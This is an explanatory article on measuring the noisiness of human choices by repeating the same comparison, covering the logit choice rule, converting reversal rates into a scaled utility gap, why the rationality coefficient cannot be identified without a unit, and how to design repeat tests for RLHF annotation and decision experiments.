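# Measuring human choice noise by repeating the same comparison

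## What asking the same question twice measures

People who face the same choice twice sometimes answer differently. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice and have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by offering people the same pair of gambles several times. Machine-learning researchers became interested more recently, because many AI systems learn what people want from human comparisons, and their developers have to assume something about how noisy those comparisons are. Repeating a comparison can measure the noise even when nobody knows which option is better for the person choosing.

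Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered Harvard students a choice between a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 (A) and an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75 (B). One student faced this pair twenty times and chose A fifteen times. B pays slightly more on average, $1.58 against $1.46, but that doesn't settle which gamble the student should have chosen, because a person may prefer the larger prize. If the student consistently valued one gamble more than the other, then for any two occasions on which the student chose differently, exactly one of the choices went to the less valued gamble. An observer can conclude this without knowing which choice it was.

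A change of answer like this is called a reversal, and the reversal rate, r, is the share of repeated comparisons in which the person picks a different option the second time. Test-retest agreement is the share in which they pick the same option both times, which equals 1 − r if they can't declare a tie. High agreement doesn't mean the answers are right, because a student who picks the less valued gamble both times still counts as agreeing.

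### The logit choice rule

The chance that a given person picks A over B on one presentation is the choice probability, p. For Tversky's student, fifteen picks in twenty put p at about 0.75. The usual way to connect p with what the person wants is the logit choice rule:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔu))

The utility gap, Δu, is how much more the person values A than B. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly choices follow that gap. At β = 0, the person picks at random, however large the gap. When β is large, the person takes the more valued option nearly every time.

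One way to derive this formula is to assume that a person has a fixed utility for each option, perceives it with a random error that changes each time, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that the Boltzmann, logit and (for pairs) Bradley-Terry models are the same model. This choice model is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of a model's outputs and a second model learns a numerical reward from their picks. RLHF researchers rarely measure β. They commonly set it to 1 or, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias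 in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, treat it as a constant, which assumes that all annotators are equally reliable.

The rule is appealing partly because it makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value, which seems right for most people most of the time. Other error models include the tremble, where the person makes a mistake with a fixed probability, no matter how large the difference in value is.

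Some made-up numbers show how the two quantities work together:

| β | Δu | βΔu | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

In the top three rows, the gap stays the same and only the noise changes. The bottom two rows show a noisy chooser who cares a lot about the difference and a careful chooser who hardly cares, yet both pick A three times in four.

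### What single answers leave open

If 100 people each answer the question once and 75 pick A, it could be that 75 firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 have the same mild preference for A and each pick it with probability 0.75. Two people drawn at random would disagree about 38% of the time in either case, so the rate of disagreement between people can't distinguish the two.

Asking the same question twice distinguishes the two crowds. In the first, nobody changes their answer. In the second, where each person chooses A with probability p = 0.75, about 38% do, because the chance of A then B is 0.75 × 0.25 and the chance of B then A is the same. This calculation assumes independence across repeats, meaning that, given p, the first answer has no effect on the second. Repetition also helps separate taste from noise when one person answers many different questions. Someone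 who takes the riskier gamble in fifteen of twenty different pairs may have a consistent taste that favours the safer one in the other five, or may be choosing noisily throughout. Repeating the pairs holds taste fixed, so any changes in the person's answers reflect noise.

Under the logit rule, repeating a question directly measures the scaled gap, βΔu, but does not separate β from Δu. A noisy chooser with a large gap can therefore still look the same as a careful chooser with a small one.

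More data on the same pair can't fix this, because utility has no natural unit. Wilcox (2007) gives an example from economics in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. A common formula for the utility of an amount of money z is z^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ measures aversion to risk. Some people leave out the divisor and write z^(1−ρ). For any ρ below 1, the two formulas rank all gambles the same way, but every utility gap differs by the factor 1 − ρ. Changing β to compensate makes the predicted choices exactly the same.

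Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove the matching result for people who teach an AI system by comparing items. They can compute a person's β from the choice probability on one pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the utility gap. That factor is the same for everyone who answers the same pair, so their βs can be compared. This worked well in simulation. With two simulated teachers whose true βs were 0.01 and 1, the rescaled estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. But the comparison depends on the framework's assumption that all the teachers share one utility function. Real people may reverse their choices on a given pair less often because they take more care, or just because they have a stronger opinion about that pair.

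Estimating β on its own requires knowing the reward gap between the options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which this gap is known. The researchers give the person a known reward function, ask for feedback as though that reward were the person's own goal, and then find the β that makes the feedback most likely. They acknowledge choosing this method for simplicity over practicality. The resulting β also describes someone working towards an assigned goal, so it may not carry over to choices about what that person actually wants.

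Even the product is hard to measure when people are very consistent. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) defined utility so that equal choice probabilities always mean equal utility gaps, but noted that this fails when choices are certain. A person who always takes six cents over five cents, and always takes a large sum over nothing, would have to value the extra cent as much as the large sum. The logit rule formally avoids this problem because p never reaches 1. In practice, though, when a person never reverses in a handful of repeats, the scaled gap is large but the data don't give an upper limit for it.

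Repeating a question also fails to detect mistakes that a person makes every time. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Someone who gives the wrong answer both times has a reversal rate of zero. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that an AI judge flags as probably biased, so their β reflects a kind of unreliability that a repeat test cannot detect.

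### Preference reversals and disagreement between people

The word "reversal" already has a different meaning in the study of decisions. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), people chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. People who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this by proposing that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards.

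The preference reversal phenomenon is a mismatch between two tasks, choosing between bets and pricing them, and it can occur without noise. A person could always choose the bet with the likelier win and always bid more for the one with the bigger prize. That person would show the phenomenon perfectly but have a reversal rate of zero when the same question is repeated. Conversely, random flips in someone's choices between two bets are little evidence of whether choosing and pricing lead people to favor different bets.

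Disagreement between people is easier to confuse with noise, because it is often the only figure available in annotation work. Freedman and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. As the two crowds of 100 show, such a rate could come entirely from differences in taste, entirely from noise within each person, or from any mix of the two. Estimating β from it therefore requires assuming how much of the disagreement is noise.

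In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue for reporting both inter-annotator agreement, which compares different people's labels, and intra-annotator agreement, which compares an annotator's labels with their own earlier ones. If people are stable but disagree with each other, the labels probably reflect different points of view. If they are also unstable, the item is ambiguous or hard, or the annotators are careless. When 16 crowdworkers labelled the same texts two weeks apart, they matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably low because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. The interpretation is also less certain than the measurement, because when two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not explain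 the agreement rates.

In a more recent dataset, annotators also disagreed with each other but were individually consistent. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. They agreed only weakly on similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.329 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). But the researchers found that individual annotators' ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in the opposite order. The ratings would have looked much noisier than they were if the researchers had measured only agreement between annotators.

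### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were repeating comparisons well before economists took an interest. In 1927, Louis Leon Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two lights more than once will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other (Moscati, *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*). Thurstone ranked the lights by how often each was called brighter. The economic theory of the following decades did not allow for this variation. Expected utility theory assumes that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility, so someone who prefers one gamble to another prefers it every time.

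In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee applied Thurstone's idea to choices about money. At Harvard in 1949, they had ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen bet small amounts of real money on a version of poker dice. A card showed a hand and a prize. The player could refuse the bet or roll five dice, winning the prize if the roll beat the hand and losing five cents if it didn't. The players knew the odds and faced the same bets repeatedly.

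For given odds, Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize at which a player accepted the bet half the time, and they treated the player as indifferent at that point. They could then calculate the prize's utility. If refusing has a utility of 0 and losing five cents has a utility of −1, a player who is indifferent when the chance of winning is one in six must give the prize a utility of 5, because a one-sixth chance of gaining 5 exactly offsets a five-sixths chance of losing 1. Mosteller and Nogee could draw a utility curve for every player except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

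They wanted to measure the value of money, and used the inconsistency mostly to find the balance point. But we can also learn about noise from the same answers. A player whose acceptance rate climbs from near zero to near 100% over a few cents is choosing precisely. If the rate rises gradually over a wide range of prizes, the player is noisier or cares less about those few cents.

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) credits Tversky with the first report of people changing their answers to a repeated question. Wilcox traces repeated-trial experiments back to Mosteller and Nogee, which fits the dates better because they published before Tversky. But Tversky's design is closer to a modern repeat test. It used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, which make ten pairs. Each pair appeared four times in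 each of five weekly sessions, or twenty times in all. Tversky mixed in ten pairs of irrelevant gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and shuffled the order of the pairs and which gamble appeared on the left. At the end of each session, the student played one of their chosen gambles for real money, which was their only pay.

The students varied widely on the pair from the opening example. One took the $5.00 gamble all twenty times, and another took it ten times. These rates aren't typical of people in general, because Tversky was looking for people whose preferences run in a circle and chose these eight students from a group of eighteen based on their preliminary answers. Six of the eight did make circular choices, including the student who took A over B fifteen times in twenty. Between neighbouring gambles, this student usually chose the larger prize, but took the $5.00 gamble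 over the $4.00 one only three times in twenty. Each of those pairs has its own scaled gap, but no single utility scale fits them all.

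## Turning a reversal rate into a logit noise parameter

Converting a reversal rate into a scaled gap takes two steps, from r to the choice probability p, and from p to x = βΔu. If the two answers are independent given p, the sequences A then B and B then A each have probability p(1 − p), so

r = 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2

The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign in front of the root, which is the probability of picking the other option. Swapping the names of A and B doesn't change how often a person reverses, so you can't tell from r which option they favour. You can usually tell from their answers, and it is simplest to let p be the probability of the option they pick more often.

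Nothing so far depends on the logit rule, which comes in only at the second step. Under that rule, p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh x, is half the sum of exp(x) and exp(−x), so

r = 1/(1 + cosh x)

and, turning this around,

|x| = arcosh(1/r − 1)

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), give the same number. At r = 0.32, for example, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8. The odds are then four to one, and |x| = ln 4 = 1.39.

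| Reversal rate r | Choice probability p | Scaled gap, absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A person who reverses their choice in 10% of repeated comparisons picks the less favoured option only about 5% of the time, because a reversal can come from picking that option in either the first or the second answer.

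The conversion is more sensitive to errors in r near either end of its range than in the middle. Lowering r from 0.25 to 0.20 adds 0.30 to |x|, but lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 adds 0.65, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 0.75. Near zero, each halving of r adds about 0.7 to |x|, so |x| grows without limit as r approaches zero.

The probit model, which assumes normally distributed errors, uses the same first step but replaces the log odds with the inverse of the normal distribution function, so r = 0.32 gives 0.84 instead of 1.39. Most of the difference comes from the units. *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* explains that the error variance is by convention 1 in probit and π²/3 in logit.

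### Rates above one half

The formula for r can be written as 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², so the true reversal rate is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the person is equally likely to pick either option. This limit applies to any two independent answers with the same p, whether or not the logit rule holds.

A measured rate can still exceed 0.5 by chance. Someone who is exactly indifferent on 20 pairs will reverse on more than 10 of them about 41% of the time. The arcosh formula has no solution in that case, and the sensible reading is that x is close to zero.

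If the reversal rate stays well above one half over a large number of repeats, one of the assumptions is wrong. The easiest one to check is that the answers were coded correctly. Researchers often swap the left and right options for the second presentation, and if they forget to swap the recorded answers back, perfectly consistent people seem to reverse every time. Even with correct coding, people who always click on the left option reverse every time the sides swap. Some people may also alternate on purpose, to hedge. Preferences may also have changed between the two occasions. If p is 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, the reversal rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

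A rate below one half doesn't rule any of this out. If a fifth of the people always click on the left and everyone else is perfectly consistent, r is 0.20 and the formula gives a plausible |x| of 2.06, even though nobody makes the noisy choices that the logit rule describes.

### More than two answers to the same question

Some experiments present each pair more than twice. Suppose a person answers K times and picks A on k of those occasions. There are K(K − 1)/2 ways to take two of the answers, and k(K − k) of them contain one A and one B. The share that differ is an estimate of the reversal rate:

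r̂ = 2k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))

With two answers, the estimated reversal rate is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. For someone who picks A in four of five answers, it is 2 × 4 × 1/(5 × 4) = 0.40.

The more obvious method, putting the observed share of A choices, 0.8, into 2p(1 − p), gives 0.32, which is too low on average. The University of Regina's *Stat 252.01 Winter 2005 Assignment #3 Solutions* (2005) proves that the natural estimate of the variance of k has an expected value of (K − 1)p(1 − p), while the true variance is Kp(1 − p). Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias and turns 0.32 into 0.40. The correction matters most when K is small. With two answers, the uncorrected method would give half the true reversal rate on average.

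Geneticists use the same calculation to estimate gene diversity, the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. In *An Unbiased Estimator of Gene Diversity with Improved Variance*, Harris and DeGiorgio (2016) explain that the original estimator comes out too low when the sample includes relatives, because their gene copies aren't independent. A reversal rate also comes out too low if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

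Although r̂ is unbiased, the x calculated from it is not. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* recounts Kolmogorov's proof that n independent yes-or-no outcomes allow unbiased estimates of polynomials in p up to degree n and of no other functions of p. Two answers are therefore enough for an unbiased estimate of the reversal rate, which is a polynomial of degree two, but no fixed number is enough for the scaled gap, which isn't a polynomial in p. Tversky's student, who took the $5.00 gamble fifteen times in twenty, has an r̂ of 0.39, which converts to an |x| of 0.99. Taking the log odds of fifteen to five directly gives 1.10. The standard error on twenty answers is around 0.5, so the choice between the two hardly matters here.

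Confusing r with the share of people who ever change their answer is a much more serious mistake. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 participants 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, never twice in a row. In 81% of the 3,811 combinations of person and pair, the person made the same choice all four times. In the other 19%, a three-to-one split has an r̂ of 0.50 and a two-two split has an r̂ of 0.67, so the average reversal rate across all combinations must be between 9.4% and 12.5%. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, which presented each pair three times in its main part, people were fully consistent in just over 78% of cases. Any split among three answers has an r̂ of 0.67, so the reversal rate there is just under 15%. The share of people who ever change their answer grows with the number of repeats, so experiments with different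 numbers of repeats are comparable only after that share is converted to a reversal rate.

### Why pooled rates mislead

Converting a reversal rate pooled across different pairs can be badly misleading, though researchers may want to pool because they rarely have many answers from one person about one pair. If half the pairs in a test are exact ties and the other half are so obvious that nobody ever reverses, the reversal rates are 0.50 and 0, and the pooled rate is 0.25. The formula then gives |x| = 1.76, which corresponds to picking the favoured option 85% of the time. No pair in the test fits that figure, because people pick each option half the time on the ties and always pick the same one on the obvious pairs.

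Because r is a nonlinear function of x, averaging the reversal rates of different pairs and converting the result to a gap doesn't give the average gap. For example, two pairs with scaled gaps of 1 and 5 have reversal rates of 0.39 and 0.01. These rates average 0.20, which converts to a gap of 2.04, but the average gap is 3. The curve of r against |x| bends downwards where r is above 1/3 and upwards where r is below it, so pooling underestimates the average |x| when all the pairs have reversal rates below 1/3 and overestimates it when they all have rates above 1/3. When a question set has pairs on both sides, the direction of the error depends on the mix.

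Real question sets mix easy and hard pairs. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), 142 people answered 91 lottery questions twice and changed slightly more than 29% of their answers on average. Treating that average as the rate for every question gives an |x| of about 1.54. But on more than half of the questions, over 30% of people changed their answer, so the remaining questions must have been easier than the average suggests. The contrast is sharper in Agranov and Ortoleva's data, where Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report inconsistency above 33% on the pairs labelled hard and below 7% on those labelled easy. The expected payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs and by at least $15 in the easy ones. An overall average for that experiment mostly reflects how many pairs of each kind the researchers included.

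Pooling people causes the same problem as pooling questions. If 25% of people reverse their choice on one pair, half of all the people may be indifferent and the other half certain.

With two answers per pair, the data can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a set of pairs that all have |x| = 1.76, since both produce reversals 25% of the time. Four answers can. The table gives the expected share of each split:

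| Split of four answers | Every pair has a scaled gap of 1.76 | Half ties, half obvious |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 53% | 56% |
| Three to one | 38% | 25% |
| Two to two | 9% | 19% |

Even splits are twice as common in the mixture, because only the ties produce many of them.

The most direct remedy is to estimate x separately for each person and pair, but this needs many repeats. With only two answers, r̂ is either 0, which makes the estimate infinite, or 1, for which the formula gives no value. Even after twenty answers, the estimate is infinite for someone who always picked the same option.

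Researchers can instead group pairs of similar difficulty and convert one rate per group. They need to sort the pairs by something other than the reversals they are about to count. Otherwise, a pair can land in the hard group because someone happened to reverse on it, and the groups will look more different than they are. Agranov and Ortoleva sorted theirs with a pretest. On easy questions most people quickly chose the same option, while on hard ones people split roughly evenly and took longer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this effectively sorted the pairs by utility gap, because people decide more slowly when two options are close in value. The response times seem more trustworthy than the splits, since an even split can also come from two camps with firm and opposite tastes, who would hardly ever reverse.

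A hierarchical model replaces fixed groups with the assumption that the scaled gaps come from a common distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. It estimates the distribution and the individual gaps together. When a pair has few answers, the model pulls that pair's estimate towards the average, so even a unanimous set of answers gets a large but finite x. This requires assuming a shape for the distribution. If every pair has only two answers, the individual estimates depend heavily on that assumption, and there is barely enough data to test it, for the reason given above.

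A model of this kind can also let people differ in how noisy they are. *Modeling Heterogeneity* (2014), a set of lecture slides from NYU Stern, warns that ignoring such differences distorts the coefficients of a logit model. One option in the slides is to let the error variance depend on observable characteristics such as age, sex and income. This captures only the differences that those characteristics predict, and two people who match on all three can still differ a great deal in how carefully they answer.

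### Getting from the scaled gap to β

All of these methods estimate x, one value for each person and pair. To get β, researchers have to divide x by the utility gap, which requires a unit for utility. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the logit rule in a way that shows the unit's role. They consider a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by at most ε on average. The most random choice pattern that meets this condition follows the logit rule, and a larger ε means a smaller β. Because ε is an amount of reward, switching from dollars to cents makes ε a hundred times larger and β a hundred times smaller, even though the person's behavior is the same.

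This is what Kaufmann and colleagues mean when they write that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward function, meaning one the researchers already know. They cite Bengs and Hüllermeier's *Preselection Bandits* (2020), which gives each option a positive value v and assumes that people choose each option with probability proportional to v^γ, where γ is the chooser's precision. Squaring every value and halving γ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the logit rule, γ is β and the logarithm of v is the utility.

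More repeats only make the estimate of the product of β and the gap more precise. Adding more pairs doesn't separate the two, because each new pair has its own unknown gap. When the same options appear in several pairs, the gaps must add up, so the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But halving all the gaps and doubling β still satisfies this constraint and leaves every choice probability the same.

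*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes β as given and proves that two reward functions produce the same logit behaviour only if they differ by certain technical transformations, which don't include simple rescaling. This may appear to contradict the point above, but once β is known, choices determine the scale of the rewards, just as they would determine β if the scale were known.

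Ratios of utility gaps don't need a unit. Suppose a person reverses 32% of the time on one pair and 10% on another. The scaled gaps are 1.39 and 2.89, so the second utility gap is about 2.1 times the first for any β that is the same for both pairs. Researchers who estimate choice models often rely on ratios for this reason. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) reports a case in which a coefficient with a true value of 0.5 was estimated at 0.185 because the model's overall scale had shrunk. The ratio between coefficients still converged on its true value as the sample grew.

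RLHF researchers commonly set the scale to 1, which is harmless as long as the setting doesn't change, because the estimated utilities are then scaled gaps. Bierlaire cautions in *Note on the scale parameter* that the scale still exists even when the data can't identify it, and that it matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. Utilities estimated from people's careful answers will predict too few reversals when the same people are tired, even if their tastes haven't changed.

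### Choosing a unit

Money is a natural unit when the options have prices. Bierlaire (2025), in *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, uses Swiss data on choices between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line. Bierlaire fixes the cost coefficient at −1, which expresses utility in francs and leaves the scale free. The estimated scale is 1.49 for one group of travellers and 0.36 for everyone else. If two options differ in utility by one unit of the model's cost variable, these scales imply reversal rates of 30% and 48%. However, no traveller answers the same question twice. The estimates combine many travellers, so differences in taste that the model leaves out count as noise, and the travellers' actual reversal rates could be much lower.

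With gambles, using a money unit also requires an assumption about attitudes to risk. Tversky's student had a scaled gap of about 1.1 in favour of the $5.00 gamble, even though its average payoff was 12.5 cents lower than the alternative's. Using average payoff as the utility gives a β of roughly −9 per dollar, which wrongly implies that the student wanted a lower average payoff, when they simply preferred the larger prize. The negative sign makes the problem obvious here, but if the student had favoured the other gamble for reasons unrelated to average payoff, β would have been positive and plausible but just as wrong.

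Researchers who don't want to assume a utility function can use the average gap in the question set as the unit. β is then the average |x| across the pairs. This summarizes reasonably well how consistently someone answers those questions, but it doesn't carry over to other questions, because the same person will have a lower β on a set with more close calls. The pooling error also applies here, because converting the overall reversal rate doesn't give the average |x|.

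A calibration phase supplies the unit by telling people what to value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used four known reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. When the reward is unknown, the paper mentions the alternative of averaging over all the reward functions the person might have, weighted by how plausible each one is. This also produces a number for β, but the unit now comes from the assumed range of rewards. Doubling the assumed spread of rewards would halve the β estimated from the same answers.

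Comparing the noise of different people is unsafe even with a well-chosen unit. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) argues that risk preferences are hard to recover with logit and probit models, even when the analyst also estimates each person's noise and lets it take almost any form. One of its examples uses two hypothetical people, Anne and Bob, with risk-aversion coefficients of 0.8 and 0.3. Under the standard formula for the utility of money, tripling every prize multiplies Bob's utility gaps by 2.16 and Anne's by only 1.25. Suppose both have a scaled gap of 1 on some pair of gambles, so that each reverses 39% of the time. If the prizes triple and β stays the same for both, Bob reverses 19% of the time and Anne 35%. An analyst who saw only the larger gambles might conclude that Anne is a much noisier chooser, although the difference comes entirely from how each of them values money.

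## Choosing which comparisons to repeat, how often and how far apart

A reversal rate depends on which pairs researchers repeat. Drawing them at random from the full question set is the safest default, because the rate then reflects the set's mix of easy and hard pairs.

Repeating hard pairs is a tough test of consistency because they produce more reversals. The gambling experiment *Experience and rationality under risk* closed in on the point where each person was indifferent, then repeated one of the last choices before it. People gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. The 29% reversal rate is probably too high for ordinary pairs because it was measured so close to indifference.

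Researchers can also deliberately choose pairs that range from easy to hard. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, gave 204 people twelve pairs of gambles twice and picked the pairs using earlier results from the same student population. For half the pairs, Wilcox expected between 30% and 70% of people to take the riskier gamble, and for the other half a more lopsided split. If a test has a larger share of hard pairs than the full question set, the researchers should weight the reversal rates for hard and easy pairs by their shares of the full set. Suppose the reversal rate is 0.40 on hard pairs and 0.10 on easy ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.25, but if only a fifth of the full set is hard, the average for that set is 0.16.

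### Two presentations or many

Researchers with a fixed number of answers to collect can show many pairs twice or a few pairs many times. The table gives the standard error of the estimated reversal rate for designs that each collect 400 answers, assuming that the true average rate is 0.25, the pairs are a random draw from a large pool, and repeated answers are independent.

| Design | Every pair has the same scaled gap | Half ties, half obvious |
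|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, 2 times each | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 100 pairs, 4 times each | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 40 pairs, 10 times each | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 20 pairs, 20 times each | 0.025 | 0.056 |

Showing each pair four times helps a little, because four answers to one pair allow six comparisons between answers, while four answers split evenly between two pairs allow only two. But when pairs differ a lot, the result of a test with only 20 pairs depends heavily on how many ties it happens to include. For estimating the average rate in a question set, it works best to show many pairs two to four times each. Estimating the scaled gap for one person on one pair takes many more presentations, such as the twenty Tversky used.

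People also change as they practise. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed pairs of gambles four times in one experiment and twelve times in another. In both, choices became more consistent as people gained experience, so a rate averaged over twelve presentations describes a more practised chooser than a rate from the first two. A few practice questions at the start reduce this problem. In Wilcox's experiment, each half began and ended with seven pairs that didn't count.

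### Lag, fillers and what to tell people

Repeating a pair in the same session is easy and leaves little time for tastes to change. The main risk is that people remember their first answer. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on a method for ranking translations, tested only AI evaluators for position bias because human annotators might remember pairs that came back in reverse order.

Waiting a few days makes people less likely to remember their first answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds, and not everyone comes back. Those who do may be more conscientious than those who don't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people whether they preferred chatbot answers that drew on stored facts about them. The main dataset covered 87 people, while ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later.

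The number of questions between two presentations of the same comparison may matter more than the number of days. In the longer of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, which took place on three days within a week, choices became less consistent as more blocks of questions separated the two presentations. Whether both presentations were on the same day made no detectable further difference. The experiment had 28 people choosing between gambles, and the result may not carry over to comparisons of writing, because a distinctive piece may be easier to remember.

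Filler questions should look like the repeated ones so that the repeats don't stand out. Ordinary pairs that appear only once can serve as fillers, so no extra questions are needed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* put at least 12 items between the two presentations. Wilcox used a gap of fifty pairs plus a short survey, but assumed without testing that earlier answers had no influence across that gap. Researchers can shuffle the fillers, at least with gambles, because Spicer and colleagues found that keeping the questions in the same order didn't make people more consistent.

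People who notice a repeat without having been warned may suspect a consistency test and try to match their first answer. But if researchers announce exactly which questions will return, some people will vary their answers on purpose. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that some questions may repeat and that they should answer each one as it seems to them at that moment. The software should also hide earlier answers.

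### Forced choices, ties and payment

The formula linking r to x assumes two possible answers, which is a reason to force people to choose. But forced answers can't distinguish a tie from a weak preference. Gerasimou (2021) found that when people could express indifference, they did so in up to 19% of comparisons on average. If they had to choose in those cases and picked at random, they would reverse half the time, which alone would add nearly ten percentage points to the reversal rate.

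Letting people decline may make their remaining choices more consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), people chose headsets from menus of different sizes. Some had to pick one every time, while others could put off the decision for a small fee. According to the *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”*, 72% of the people who could defer never contradicted themselves across menus, compared with 56% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap may exist because people who defer make fewer choices that could conflict.

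People are also inconsistent about declining to choose, though. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, 3.9% of respondents rejected both options the first time and 7.9% did so on the repeat, but few did so both times. 57.9% of respondents gave the same answer twice. The other 42.1% is not a reversal rate in the sense used here, because it includes people who moved between choosing an option and choosing neither. Similarly, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent.

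Researchers can avoid this by forcing a choice and then asking how the person made it. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people after each choice between two headsets whether they preferred the one they chose or found both equally good and picked at random. This keeps the choice to two possible answers for the formula and still identifies many of the ties.

When choices have real consequences, researchers usually pay out one randomly drawn choice. Spicer and colleagues drew one trial at the end and played the gamble the person had picked. If every choice paid, people could balance a risky choice on one question with a safe choice on another. A single draw gives them a reason to treat each question as the only one, although Wilcox notes that economists disagree about how well this works. People can still hedge between two presentations of the same pair, because picking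 each option once gives an even chance of getting either. The reward can also be a product. In the headset experiment, one in four participants could win the headset they had chosen from a randomly drawn menu.

### How many repeats are enough

If n is the number of independent repeats, the standard error of r is √(r(1 − r)/n). Dividing this by r² sinh x, which is how quickly r changes with x, gives the standard error of x. With r = 0.25 and n = 200, the standard error of r is 0.031, and the scaled gap x is 1.76 ± 0.17. A 95% interval for r runs from 0.19 to 0.31. Converting its ends to x gives an interval of about 1.44 to 2.13, which is slightly lopsided because the relationship between r and x is curved.

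Since r² sinh x equals r√(1 − 2r), the standard error of x can also be written as

√((1 − r)/(n · r · (1 − 2r)))

The error in x is smallest when r is about 0.29, where a person picks the favoured option 82% of the time. Pairs that are nearly tied are therefore not the most informative for measuring x. At r = 0.45, the same 200 repeats give an error of 0.25 on a scaled gap of only 0.65.

These formulas assume that repeats are independent, so they understate the error when a few people supply most of the repeats. Someone who is careless on one pair is likely to be careless on the next, so that person's tenth repeat adds less information than a first repeat from someone new. With m repeats per person, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)c, where c is the correlation between repeats from the same person. If c is 0.1 and 100 people each provide two repeats, the factor is 1.1, and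 the 200 repeats give as much information as about 182 independent ones. If ten people each provide twenty, the factor is 2.9, the repeats give only as much information as 69 independent ones, and the error in x rises from 0.17 to 0.29. Repeating the same few pairs causes the same loss, because reversals on one pair are also correlated.

The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show how much uncertainty a small test leaves. People chose the same side 68.0% of the time. If c is again 0.1, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%. Agreement was 73.9% when people had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but it's only about 1.4 standard errors even before allowing for clustering. The researchers used only the "much better"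 pairs to test their model.

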